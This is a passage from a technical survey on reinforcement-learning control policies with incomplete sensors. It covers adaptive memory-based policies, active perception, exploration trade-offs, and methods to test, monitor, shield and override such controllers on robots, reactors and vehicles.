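$$P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D},h_t)\;\propto\;P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})\,P(h_t\mid\mathcal{M}).$$

The last factor is the probability that plant $\mathcal{M}$ would have responded to the policy's commands as the real one did.

The 2021 paper gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favors the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is better. The robot's sensors capture everything relevant to the task,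 so it is uncertain only because it has seen too few maps.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, prove that a policy without memory can do far worse than one that adapts. Their example is a corridor with positions from $-n$ to $n$. The policy starts in the middle and loses one point per step until it finds the exit, which is equally likely to be at either end. The data never reached the ends, so they give no hint. A policy with memory walks $n$ steps to one end and, if it finds no exit, $2n$ steps to the other. It loses

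$$\tfrac12\,n+\tfrac12\,(3n)=2n$$

points on average. A policy that acts only on its current position cannot tell whether it has already tried one end. Even if it chooses directions at random with the best possible probabilities, it loses at least $n^2/2$ points. For $n=100$, that is at least 5,000 points instead of 200.

Conservative training does not help in the corridor because the policy still cannot record that one end was a dead end. However, the example is built to make the gap large, and its exit has only two possible positions. The theorem does not establish how often real plants resemble this example.

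### Locked doors and new mazes

Ghosh and colleagues also built an algorithm, APE-V, that approximates the ideal policy with several value networks. Each network $\hat Q_k$ represents one guess about the plant, and all start a run with equal weight. After each step, the algorithm compares what a network predicted with the reward and next state that followed. A network's weight $w_k$ changes according to

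$$w_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{w_k\,e^{-\delta_k^2}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\delta_j^2}},$$

where $\delta_k$ is the size of its error. If one of two equally weighted networks is exactly right and the other is wrong by 2 points, the first network's weight rises from 50% to about 98%. The policy receives the weights as an input, and its training covers many combinations of weights, so it can respond to any that arise. The update needs the reward during operation, which many physical systems cannot measure.

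In one test, an agent had 50 steps to leave a room with four doors. A photograph of an airplane, car, ship or truck indicated which door was unlocked. If a policy without memory misclassified the photograph, it kept trying the same locked door until time ran out. The adaptive policy moved on to another door, and it often succeeded even when only one of its five networks had classified the photograph correctly. A conservative policy, which penalized actions on which the networks disagreed, did worse than a single network. It sometimes tried no door at all, because standing still was the only action on which the networks agreed.

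The gains were smaller in more standard tests. After training on data from 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new mazes and a conservative policy solved 75%, with overlapping error ranges. With only 200 training mazes, they solved 31% and 23%. APE-V beat a comparable conservative method on four of five simulated walking and running tasks, by 0.7 to 4.2 points on a scale where scores ranged up to about 100, and lost by 3.3 points on the fifth. Ghosh and colleagues call these last gains relatively minor and suggest that the datasets left few distinct possibilities to choose between.

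### Training a policy to use its memory

A recurrent network can learn to identify a plant without separate value networks or explicit probabilities. For the plant with unknown sign, a simulator would draw $b$ at the start of each training run and hold it fixed. The network would receive its past commands as well as the readings, because a change in $x$ reveals $b$ only when compared with the command that caused it. The reward has to cover several steps because the benefit of a test command comes later. If training counted only the next squared error, the expected value of that error would be $x^2+u^2$, and the best command would be zero.

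Privileged information can make this training easier. In the usual teacher-student method, a teacher policy is trained with access to the hidden quantities, and a student policy is then trained to reproduce the teacher's commands from readings and memory alone. A teacher that receives $b$ as an input commands $-x$ or $x$, whichever is right, and never makes a test move because it already has the information a test would provide. At the first step, the student has no information about which command the teacher would choose. If it is trained to minimize the average squared difference from the teacher's commands, it learns to output their average, which is zero. A zero command reveals nothing about $b$, so the student still lacks that information at the next step and never moves. A student that learned the probabilities of the two commands and picked one at random would be able to infer $b$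 from the result.

The method works better when ordinary operation reveals the hidden quantity, as in walking, where every step gives evidence about the load and the ground. Rapid motor adaptation, introduced for legged robots in 2021, has two training stages. The first trains a policy that receives a short numerical code computed from privileged information about the robot and its surroundings. The second trains another network to estimate this code from recent readings and commands, typically those from the last 50 time steps. On the robot, the estimated code changes while both networks' weights stay fixed.

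A 2025 successor, FRMA, divides the training into four stages:

1. Train a policy and a code with access to the full state.
2. Train a network to predict, from the full state, what a recurrent network's memory would contain. Training can then start in the middle of a run with a realistic memory.
3. Train the recurrent network to estimate the code from observations and commands.
4. Train a copy of the policy further, using the estimated codes.

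In operation, the recurrent network updates its memory once per step instead of rereading a window of past data. FRMA was tested on six simulated machines whose sensors left out quantities such as velocities. On a two-legged running robot it scored 5,050, compared with 5,747 for a policy that received the full state and 2,173 for the 2021 method. On a humanoid, the corresponding scores were 4,585, 4,621 and 1,920. When observations were set to zero at random, FRMA's humanoid score fell to 1,425. The tests varied what the sensors reported but not the machines, so they did not show whether the policy could recognize a worn motor. That is harder than estimating a velocity, which takes only two successive positions.

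The fourth stage matters because a policy trained on exact values may respond badly to estimates. Lanier, Xu and colleagues report this problem in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulated control tasks, which used images as observations, policies trained first on the true state tended to perform poorly because small errors in the predicted state disrupted them. Their method trains the state predictor and the policy together and gives the policy only predictions. Engineers can then check whether a bad command came from a wrong state estimate or from a wrong response to a correct one. The basic method assumes that recent observations determine the state, so it cannot represent uncertainty between two possible states. A variant adds a few learned inputs for information that the prediction leaves out.

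### Learning to look

When ordinary operation does not reveal what is missing, the policy has to learn to search for it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, use extra sensors to judge the policy's actions during training instead of training a teacher. Their method, AAWR, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{A(s,z,a)/\beta}\,\log\pi(a\mid z)\Big].$$

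The policy $\pi$ receives only $z$, a summary of its own observations. As in COOPO, it gives more weight to imitating actions with a high advantage $A$, and a smaller $\beta$ strengthens this preference. Here $A$ also depends on the privileged state $s$. Because $A$ measures what a policy with limited sensors achieves, it can be high for a movement that only brings an object into view. A teacher that knows where the object is would never demonstrate that movement.

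In one simulation, a robot arm's wrist camera could not see the whole workspace. A student policy trained by a fully informed teacher learned to move toward the middle and succeeded 80% of the time, failing when the object lay in a corner out of view. A policy trained with AAWR learned to scan the workspace first and succeeded 100% of the time.

The policy had to pick up a piece of candy with a real robot arm and no camera, using the arm's joint positions and the candy's starting position. During training, an estimate of the candy's current position was also available.

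| Training | Grasped | Picked up |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47% | 41% |
| Offline, without extra sensors | 65% | 62% |
| Offline, with extra sensors | 88% | 71% |
| Offline, then on the robot, without extra sensors | 71% | 55% |
| Offline, then on the robot, with extra sensors | 94% | 89% |

The best policy's success is partly due to 1,200 further training steps on the robot. The success rate would be 71% if the robot had to use the offline-trained policy unchanged. The policy also learned to try again at the original location when the candy slipped from the gripper.

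In four harder tests, an arm used its wrist camera to search shelves and cabinets for a toy, then handed control to a general-purpose policy for the grasp. The search policy was trained entirely offline. With it, the arm completed 40% to 50% of attempts, compared with 10% to 33% for the general-purpose policy alone, which has no memory. A hand-programmed search of every hiding place completed 22% to 45% and did slightly better than the trained search on one of the four tasks, but it took three to seven times as many steps. The programmed search is therefore a serious alternative when an engineer can list the hiding places and the extra time is acceptable.

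### A control law computed in advance

Control theorists have proposed a different division of labor, in which a computer finds the control law offline and only an estimate changes in operation. Malikopoulos (2023), in *Separation of learning and control for cyber–physical systems*, runs the real plant and an imperfect model side by side and sends both the same commands. Let $X_t$ be the model's state and $\hat X_t$ the plant's. The information state is their joint probability distribution given the model's observations $Y$ and the commands $U$ so far:

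$$\Pi_t=p\big(X_t,\hat X_t\mid Y_{0:t},\,U_{0:t-1}\big).$$

The information state depends on the commands the controller gave but not on the rule that produced them. A designer can therefore compute the best command for every possible information state in advance, and the system only has to determine its current information state while it runs. Such control laws are called separated control strategies.

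*On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Malikopoulos, 2022) describes how this could work for automated vehicles at an intersection without traffic lights. A simple model treats each vehicle as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded, but real vehicles differ in weight and receive each other's positions late. The designer would compute acceleration profiles for many possible positions and speeds of the real vehicles, rather than one profile for ideal vehicles, and then use incoming data to select among them.

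The 2023 paper proves that the precomputed control law is optimal for the real plant once the information state is known. The learning method must still estimate that information state, which is hard because it is a distribution that includes the state of a plant whose equations are unknown. The proof does not bound the losses while the estimate is still wrong.

Kounatidis and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Combined Learning and Control*, examine how much a designer can settle in advance. Their offline problem adds a penalty to the model's cost at each step, $\beta_t(X_t-\hat x_t)^2$, where $\hat x_t$ is a possible state of the real plant. With the right weights $\beta_t$, the solution is also optimal for the real plant. For a plant with one state variable and no noise, they show the designer can choose the weights without knowing how the real state evolves, provided that the cost doesn't include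 control effort and that commands affect the model and the plant equally. The second condition excludes the plant with unknown sign. If the cost does include control effort, every weight except the last depends on the unknown plant, and the system has to learn those weights from data. To find a consistent trajectory, they use a lookup table, which they describe as effective for small problems, such as those with two steps.

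A wrong model can still lead to the right commands. *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control* (Malikopoulos, 2026) gives conditions under which the model and the plant have the same optimal commands even though their states evolve differently. The two must match in the trade-off that determines each command, between its immediate cost and its effect on later costs. The analysis assumes no noise and sensors that measure the full state, so it does not yet cover incomplete sensors.

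### Should offline training leave room to explore?

Most offline methods discourage actions that are rare in the data. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that this is the wrong default for policies that will keep improving through interaction. They want offline training to produce an initial policy that can remember what has happened, try uncertain actions that may be valuable, and correct itself when they fail. If training reduces the probability of an action almost to zero, later experience may never show that the action was good.

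The paper lists two ways a policy can adapt while its weights stay fixed. The policy can respond to its history, or it can plan by searching over imagined futures before each command. The other two ways the paper lists change the weights, either temporarily or permanently.

Ni and colleagues also present the opposing view, that caution should come first. Value estimates for unfamiliar actions tend to be too high, and one such action can do serious harm in a high-stakes system. They reply that long-horizon planning can also control overestimation and that an adaptive policy can still avoid risk. But they concede that some conservatism may remain necessary, and that overestimation becomes a major problem again once explicit conservatism is relaxed.

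Much of the disagreement depends on what a failed attempt costs. Suppose that a familiar command earns 1 point per step for 20 steps. An untried command would earn 3 points per step with probability 30%, but with probability 70% it would lose 2. A policy that has to choose once and for all should keep the familiar command and earn 20. A policy that can try the other command once and then decide earns

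$$0.3\times60+0.7\times(-2+19)=29.9$$

on average. If a failed attempt costs more than about 16 points instead of 2, the attempt is no longer worthwhile. Exploring is therefore easier to justify in a hotel than on a walking robot. The attempt also stops paying if the chance of success is really below about 7%, so an adaptive policy with an overoptimistic prior can do worse than a cautious one.

The experimental evidence is inconclusive. On the earlier NeoRL benchmark, the Bayesian-inspired method without explicit conservatism scored higher than CQL but lower than the best conservative method. Ni and colleagues note that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves through interaction, and that most work on adaptation has used small, illustrative problems. They propose scoring policies over several consecutive runs on the same plant, carrying memory from one run to the next.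 For a plant that operates continuously, this would show whether the benefits of early experiments outweigh the losses they cause.

### Conditions outside training

Evidence can only change how a policy weighs the possibilities it learned to consider. If training on the plant with unknown sign included only $b=1$ and $b=-1$, the policy may learn to infer the sign and assume the size is 1. On a plant with $b=3$, it would infer the right sign, command $-x$ and turn an error of 1 into −2, then 4, then −8. A policy that had learned the division formula would handle $b=3$, but both policies would have earned the same reward in training.

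The epistemic POMDP assumes that the plant stays the same throughout a run, so a policy trained on it can be slow to respond when the plant changes. Suppose that each reading favors the true sign by four to one. After ten readings from a plant with $b=1$, the odds favor that sign by about a million to one. If someone then reverses the wiring, the policy needs ten contrary readings to return to even odds. To react faster, it has to train on runs in which the plant changes partway through, so that it learns to give old evidence less weight.

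Memory also cannot separate conditions that produce the same readings, such as the open window and the faulty thermometer in the heated room.

### Test moves and quiet periods

With noisy sensors, a policy may misjudge the sign of $b$ after a small test move. Suppose each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the policy judges the sign from whether the error rose or fell. A test move of 0.1 then gives the wrong sign about 8% of the time, and a move of 0.2 about 0.2% of the time. But if the error is 1 and the plant is damaged when the error exceeds 1.15, the larger move causes damage half the time, whichever direction the policy chooses. Several small moves would be safer, but the error stays uncorrected while the policy makes them.

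When a plant is running well and the error is zero, the command is zero too, so the readings are the same whether a positive command would raise or lower the error. If this sign changes during a quiet period, the policy cannot detect the change until a disturbance arrives. Suppose a disturbance then pushes the error to 1. The policy issues the command that used to be right, and the error doubles to 2, which is the first evidence of the change. If the memory covers just the last 50 steps, a long quiet period also removes the earlier evidence of the sign. Engineers can add small, regular test signals to keep recent evidence in memory, but these cause constant small errors and extra wear.

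### A policy's own commands as evidence

A problem similar to the copycat problem can affect policies that infer hidden conditions. Suppose a policy learns by imitating operators who can usually see how the motor is wired, and each of their commands is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Their logged commands are good evidence about $b$ because the operators knew something that the log omits. When the policy is deployed, its own first command is a guess and provides no information about $b$. If the policy still treats that command as an operator's, it becomes 90% confident in whichever sign it guessed.

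Real evidence may then be too weak to correct it. Suppose the guess is wrong and the next reading favors the other sign by four to one. The policy's confidence in its guess should fall from 50% to 20%. Because it also counts its own command, at nine to one, its confidence is

$$\frac{0.9\times1}{0.9\times1+0.1\times4}\approx69\%.$$

The policy therefore repeats the wrong command. After a second command and a second reading that contradicts it, the policy's confidence rises to about 84%, when it should be about 6%. Longer memory makes this worse because it holds more of the policy's own commands. When a policy learns by trial and error in a simulator, its early commands are not based on hidden knowledge of $b$, so training rewards it for relying on the plant's response instead.

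## How can a failing policy be detected before and during operation?

Engineers can test a fixed policy before installing it, and they can monitor or override it while it runs. Estimates from logged data can help screen out poor policies, but only tests show what a policy does when its own commands drive the plant. Tests can miss rare faults and conditions that nobody thought to include. Monitors and overrides respond to what happens during operation, but they often rely on the same incomplete readings as the policy.

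### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes 300 trials without failing, the upper limit on its estimated failure rate is about 1%. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and engineers need 473 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

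The same rule applies to operating time. Showing that a controller fails less than once per million hours takes about three million failure-free hours, or 342 years on one plant. A thousand identical plants could accumulate those hours in 125 days if they all ran the same weights. Each new version of the policy restarts the count, unless engineers can show that the old results still apply.

The trials must also resemble real operation. Three hundred successful runs in mild weather are weak evidence that a policy will work in winter. If a fault occurs in one run out of 1,000, 300 random trials have only a 26% chance of including it. Engineers can instead create the fault deliberately. If the policy then succeeds in 300 trials with the fault present, it probably fails in less than 1% of such runs, which means this fault causes failures in less than 0.001% of all runs. To make this estimate,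 engineers have to know that the fault exists and how often it occurs.

### Tests in simulation

Simulators make it practical to run many trials. El Hariry, Cini and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control*, trained ten networks to turn the small satellite ArgoMoon, one for normal operation and nine for cases with a failed reaction wheel. They ran each network through 10,000 simulated maneuvers and recorded the worst pointing error at every step. With all wheels working, the worst error fell to 0.01 radians (about 0.6°) in less than 100 seconds. By the formula above, the failure rate is below about 0.03% per maneuver, but only for the simulated satellite and for maneuvers that start with the wheels at rest.

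A simulation can show how much a missing measurement worsens a policy's performance only if it withholds that measurement from the policy and varies the hidden quantity. Researchers often neglect this, at least in cybersecurity, a different field with similar methods. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies that applied deep reinforcement learning to security tasks. In 20, the researchers clearly treated a partially observable task as fully observable without compensating, and another 20 had lesser problems of this kind. Only 8 of these 40 papers acknowledged the issue.

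McFadden and colleagues also fixed one such environment, in which several attack strings looked identical to the learner. Giving each string its own input value raised the average share of vulnerabilities found from 75.2% to 85.3% over 20 training runs, although the confidence intervals overlap.

### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the policy runs on the real control computer while another computer simulates the plant. El Hariry and colleagues translated their networks into C and installed them in the satellite's real-time operating system. The onboard computer exchanged commands and measurements with the real attitude control unit, and a separate processor simulated the satellite's motion.

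Such a test can expose late commands, numerical errors and wrong units that an ordinary simulation leaves out. The satellite's control networks still turned it toward its targets, which the team attributes to training with random delays of 0.5 to 1 second. But these tests run in real time, so the team ran only tens of them across all the networks. Thirty successes with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The satellite's motion was also simulated, so the tests could not reveal a wrong estimate of its inertia.

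### Formal verification

Formal verification calculates what can happen in every possible run of a model, instead of sampling runs. It is easiest for a fixed policy with a small memory. The plant's state and the policy's memory together determine the probabilities of what happens next, so a computer can add up the probabilities of all paths to an unsafe state.

Take a policy that shuts down the cooling line after two flow alarms in a row. It needs to remember only whether the last reading was an alarm. If each reading is an alarm with probability $p$, the probability $q_n$ that the line is still running after $n$ readings satisfies

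$$q_n=(1-p)\,q_{n-1}+p(1-p)\,q_{n-2},\qquad q_0=q_1=1,$$

because a run without two alarms in a row starts either with silence or with an alarm followed by silence. With a stuck valve, $p=0.8$, and the probability that the line is still running after ten readings is 0.2%. With a healthy valve, $p=0.1$, and the probability of a needless shutdown within ten readings is 8%. Both figures are exact for this model. If the flow meter ages until $p=0.4$ for a healthy valve, the probability of a needless shutdown is 71%, but the verification does not show this unless engineers include aging in the model.

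*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a taxiway. Because it is impossible to model every image the camera might produce, the paper replaces the camera and its vision network with a table of how often each true position leads to each estimate. Verification software then uses the table to calculate how often the aircraft would leave the safe area. The table treats errors at successive steps as independent given the true position, an assumption that a dirty lens would break by causing the same error repeatedly.

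Verification is much harder for a neural network with a continuous memory because the memory can take infinitely many states. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues note in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that current methods for verifying neural networks do not scale to the large ones in autonomous vehicles.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor gives each run a score for how unusual it looks and raises an alarm when the score is too high. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the detection time as

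$$T_\delta=\inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t)>\delta\},$$

where $\tau_t$ is the record of observations and actions so far, $s$ is the score and $\delta$ is the threshold. Lowering $\delta$ leads to earlier detection but more false alarms.

The simplest monitors compare readings with those in the training data. Others predict the next reading from the current one and the command, which can reveal a weakened pump even when each reading looks normal on its own. More elaborate scores do not always work better. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that comparing forward predictions with backward ones gave no additional benefit, and that using only forward predictions detected problems sooner. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat more complex detectors with just two statistics, an average over the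 run and a measure of similarity to the training data. It needs about 600 times less computation, which matters on a small controller board.

A monitor must cover both sudden and slow changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives as examples a lighting failure in a warehouse and the gradual growth of plants around a farm robot. If a thermometer drifts by 0.01 °C per day, the drift within an hour is too small for a short-term monitor to detect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that the policy also affects its own future inputs. An alarm may therefore mean that the policy has steered a system with no fault into unfamiliar conditions.

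These monitors need only examples of normal operation, not knowledge of the hidden state. They therefore cannot detect a fault that leaves the readings and commands looking normal. For example, they would miss the faulty thermometer in the heated room if the training data included open windows.

Some monitors check for signs of failure rather than unfamiliar inputs, because a policy can handle unfamiliar inputs safely and fail on familiar ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks for erratic changes in a robot's planned movements and uses a vision-language model to detect when the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress. Given only successful runs and a written description of the task, Sentinel detected more than 97% of previously unknown failures in simulated and real tests.

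### Why most alarms may be false

A high detection rate does not make an alarm trustworthy if faults are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of hours are faulty, and that a monitor catches 95% of them but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. The probability that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.001\times0.95}{0.001\times0.95+0.999\times0.01}\approx9\%.$$

In 100,000 hours there are 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 9% of alarms are correct. Catching every fault would hardly change that share, but reducing false alarms to 0.1% of normal hours would raise it to about 49%.

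Engineers could also require alarms in two consecutive hours. If the monitor's errors are independent from hour to hour and a fault lasts at least two hours, about 90% of these double alarms are correct. This requirement delays the warning and slightly reduces the number of faults detected. If unusual weather causes false alarms for days at a time, a second alarm adds little evidence of a fault.

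False-alarm rates also depend on the length of time they cover. *Progress Probes P²* counts a successful run as a false positive if the monitor raises an alarm at any point in it. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per hour would raise a false alarm in about 21% of 24-hour runs.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* warns that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the monitor. But an alarm that is right 9% of the time can still justify a minor response. If the response prevents the damage, it is worthwhile whenever an unhandled fault would cause more than about 12 times the loss that responding does. A robot could slow down at every alarm and stop only after stronger evidence.

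### Error limits from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit that future errors will stay within, with a chosen probability. It does not require a formula for how the errors are distributed. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, applied it to a simulated vehicle whose sensors measure position with noise and do not measure velocity. They simulated 500 runs, recorded the largest error of the state estimate in each run, and used the 476th smallest of these errors as the limit.

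If a new run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so the error stays within the limit with a probability of at least $476/501$, or 95%. The limit was 0.074, and the obstacle radius was 2. Jahanshahi and Chen enlarged the obstacles to allow for this error and its growth between measurements, then corrected any command that would take the vehicle too close. Under their assumptions about the plant and the estimator, the true vehicle avoids the obstacles for the whole five-second run with at least 95% probability, and in simulation it did so in more than 95% of runs.

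The method needs the true state only during calibration, so engineers could get it from a borrowed sensor or a simulator. The new run must also resemble the calibration runs. If a thermometer starts to drift after calibration, its errors can exceed the calibrated limit without any sign in the readings. Changing the policy can also invalidate the limit, because the plant then visits different states. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore calibrated with the obstacle-avoidance filter already in place.

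The 95% is an average over runs, so if 10% of runs take place in fog, the estimate could stay within the limit in every clear run but in only half of the foggy ones.

### Shields that use beliefs

A shield blocks commands that could lead to an unsafe state. If the controller measures the full state, the shield can look up which commands are safe in that state. For systems with hidden states, Scarbro and colleagues used conformal prediction to find a set of likely states and allowed a command only if it was safe in all of them.

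Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used the belief instead. Their shield allows action $a$ if

$$\sum_s b(s)\,\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is safe in }s]\ \ge\ \beta,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the action is safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that running the cooling line is safe only with a healthy valve. After one alarm, the valve is healthy with probability 53%, so the shield lets the line run if $\beta=0.5$ but not if $\beta=0.9$.

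That calculation requires an exact false-alarm rate. If engineers know only that the rate is between 5% and 40%, the probability that the valve is healthy is between 36% and 82%. Scarbro and Mangal's most cautious shield tracks the whole range of beliefs and uses the least favorable one. With $\beta=0.5$, it would block the line.

Other shields track only which states are possible, as in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025). They don't need accurate probabilities, but they can be too strict. No sequence of alarms and silences can rule out a stuck valve, so such a shield would never let the line run.

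Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields with a learned policy in simulation. The table shows two of the tasks, with each shield's threshold chosen to minimize failures. A run counts as stuck when the shield blocks every action.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Obstacle grid: failed | Obstacle grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
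| One belief from all observations | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Range of beliefs, sampled | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| Range of beliefs, outer limits | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

None of these shields made either task both safe and reliable. The shield that uses only the latest observation prevented most failures by blocking almost every run. In the obstacle grid, 50 states produce only three observations, and the shield that tracks the full range of beliefs completed 14% of runs. On a pole-balancing task, where each observation nearly identifies the state, every shield completed 97% to 99% of runs, so better sensors may help more than a better shield.

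The guarantees also weaken over time. If each action is safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guaranteed probability of 20 safe steps in a row is $0.95^{20}\approx36\%$, and for 100 steps it is 0.6%. In the taxiing test with $\beta=0.95$, 66% of 20-step runs avoided failure.

### Barrier functions on estimated states

A control barrier function does a similar job for continuous commands. Engineers define a function $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. A filter then finds the command $u$ closest to the policy's command $u_\pi$ that does not approach the boundary too quickly:

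$$\min_u\|u-u_\pi\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

For a robot moving toward the edge of a platform, $h$ can be its distance from the edge. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 1 m away and up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.2 m away. If the estimated distance is 0.3 m too large, the filter can let the robot go over the edge while the estimated distance is still positive. Subtracting 0.3 m from the estimate prevents this. The filter therefore needs a model of how commands change the state, a state estimate and a bound on the estimate's error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most robust versions of the method instead assume the controller has the true state.

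*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) tested such filters on a tracked robot that had to pass two obstacles on a raised platform. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, so the estimate's accuracy varied as the robot moved. With no margin for estimation error, the robot fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. A fixed margin kept it safe but pushed it far from its planned path. A margin that depended only on the distance to the boundary had worked in simulation, but it led to a safety violation on the real robot because it did not respond to changes in the estimate's accuracy.

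The best filter adjusted the margin to the current uncertainty. At each step it calculated how much the safe command would differ between possible true positions around the estimate, and set the margin based on that difference. The robot stayed safe and spent 16.6 seconds off its planned path, compared with 35.8 seconds with the fixed margin. Some deviation was necessary because the planned path broke the safety limits. The calculation took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available per step. The method still depends on the estimator's uncertainty being correct, and the robot's planned path came from a conventional controller, not a learned policy.

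Some newer methods address other limits of these filters. Lin and Egerstedt (2026), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, bound the probability of staying safe for a finite time when both the plant and the measurements are noisy. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for limited actuator strength by using the estimated state to predict whether a backup maneuver could still keep the plant safe.

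### Correcting commands in a simulated reactor

Barrier functions require a model of the plant, which the owner of an old chemical reactor may not have. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) instead learned a correction from recorded data. They simulated a reactor that makes polymer and releases heat. The policy receives noisy measurements of temperature and two concentrations, but not of the initiator that starts the reaction or the radicals it produces.

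A neural network learns to predict a cost $\hat c(o,a)$, the distance from the temperature and concentration targets. Before each command $a$ reaches the plant, the system shifts it in the direction that lowers this predicted cost:

$$a\leftarrow a-\eta\,\nabla_a\hat c(o,a).$$

The designers made the network convex in $a$, so for any given observation, any local minimum of the predicted cost is also a global minimum. The policy's weights do not change.

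The team applied the correction to an imitation policy and to one trained by implicit Q-learning, an offline method that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the log. On their scale, the worst recorded run scores 0 and the best scores 100:

| Policy | Startup | Higher temperature, less polymer | Lower temperature, more polymer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded controllers | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 44.5 |
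| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy but hardly changed the average score of the strong one. During startup, it lowered the strong policy's average slightly but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1. An unrestricted network predicted costs more accurately than the convex one, but its corrections worked less well. Good corrections depend on the network correctly predicting how a change in the command affects the cost.

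Durkin and colleagues call the correction a safety layer, but it does not guarantee safety. It does not need an estimate of the hidden concentrations, and its cost function measures distance from the targets rather than from a runaway reaction.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex design combines a high-performance learned controller with a simple, trusted one. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the trusted controller takes over when the monitored state indicates that continuing with the learned one would violate the safety conditions.

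The monitor must switch to the fallback controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². Braking takes 10 m. A reaction delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1 m, and a possible 2 m error in the measured distance adds another 2 m, so the monitor must switch when an obstacle appears to be 13 m away. If a wet road halves the braking force, the required distance is 23 m. The monitor therefore needs the value of every hidden quantity that affects recovery, or must use a worst-case value. Always assuming a wet road is safer but interrupts the learned policy more often.

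Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built this design for a real inverted pendulum and a wheeled rover. For the pendulum, they calculated a region of states from which the fallback controller can restore balance. This was harder to calculate for the rover, so they set limits on its speed and distance to obstacles. The monitor and fallback ran in a protected part of the computer so that a delayed or compromised neural network could not disable them. In both systems, the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned components. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between the network and the fallback can itself make a system unstable, so the rule for returning control must also be designed carefully.

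A larger recoverable region leaves the learned policy more freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarged this region for a mobile robot by switching between fallback controllers suited to different conditions. The robot stayed safe under injected faults, and also when it used an imitation-trained controller.

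### When the monitor shares the policy's sensors

Critics of these safeguards object that a wrong reading can cause errors in both the policy and its monitor. If both use the thermometer that reads 2 °C low, the monitor classifies an overheated room as comfortable. Even a small share of common errors can make a second check much less effective. Suppose the policy and the monitor each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.01% of obstacles. If a tenth of each one's misses have a common cause, such as fog, and the rest are independent, both miss about 0.11%.

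Designers can respond by giving the monitor different sensors or a different method. Bansal and colleagues describe a vehicle safety layer that detects obstacles by applying a classical geometric algorithm to distance measurements from LiDAR, a laser sensor. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if $y\ge kx+b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and settings. This guarantee covers low obstacles only when they are close, so the vehicle has to limit its speed.

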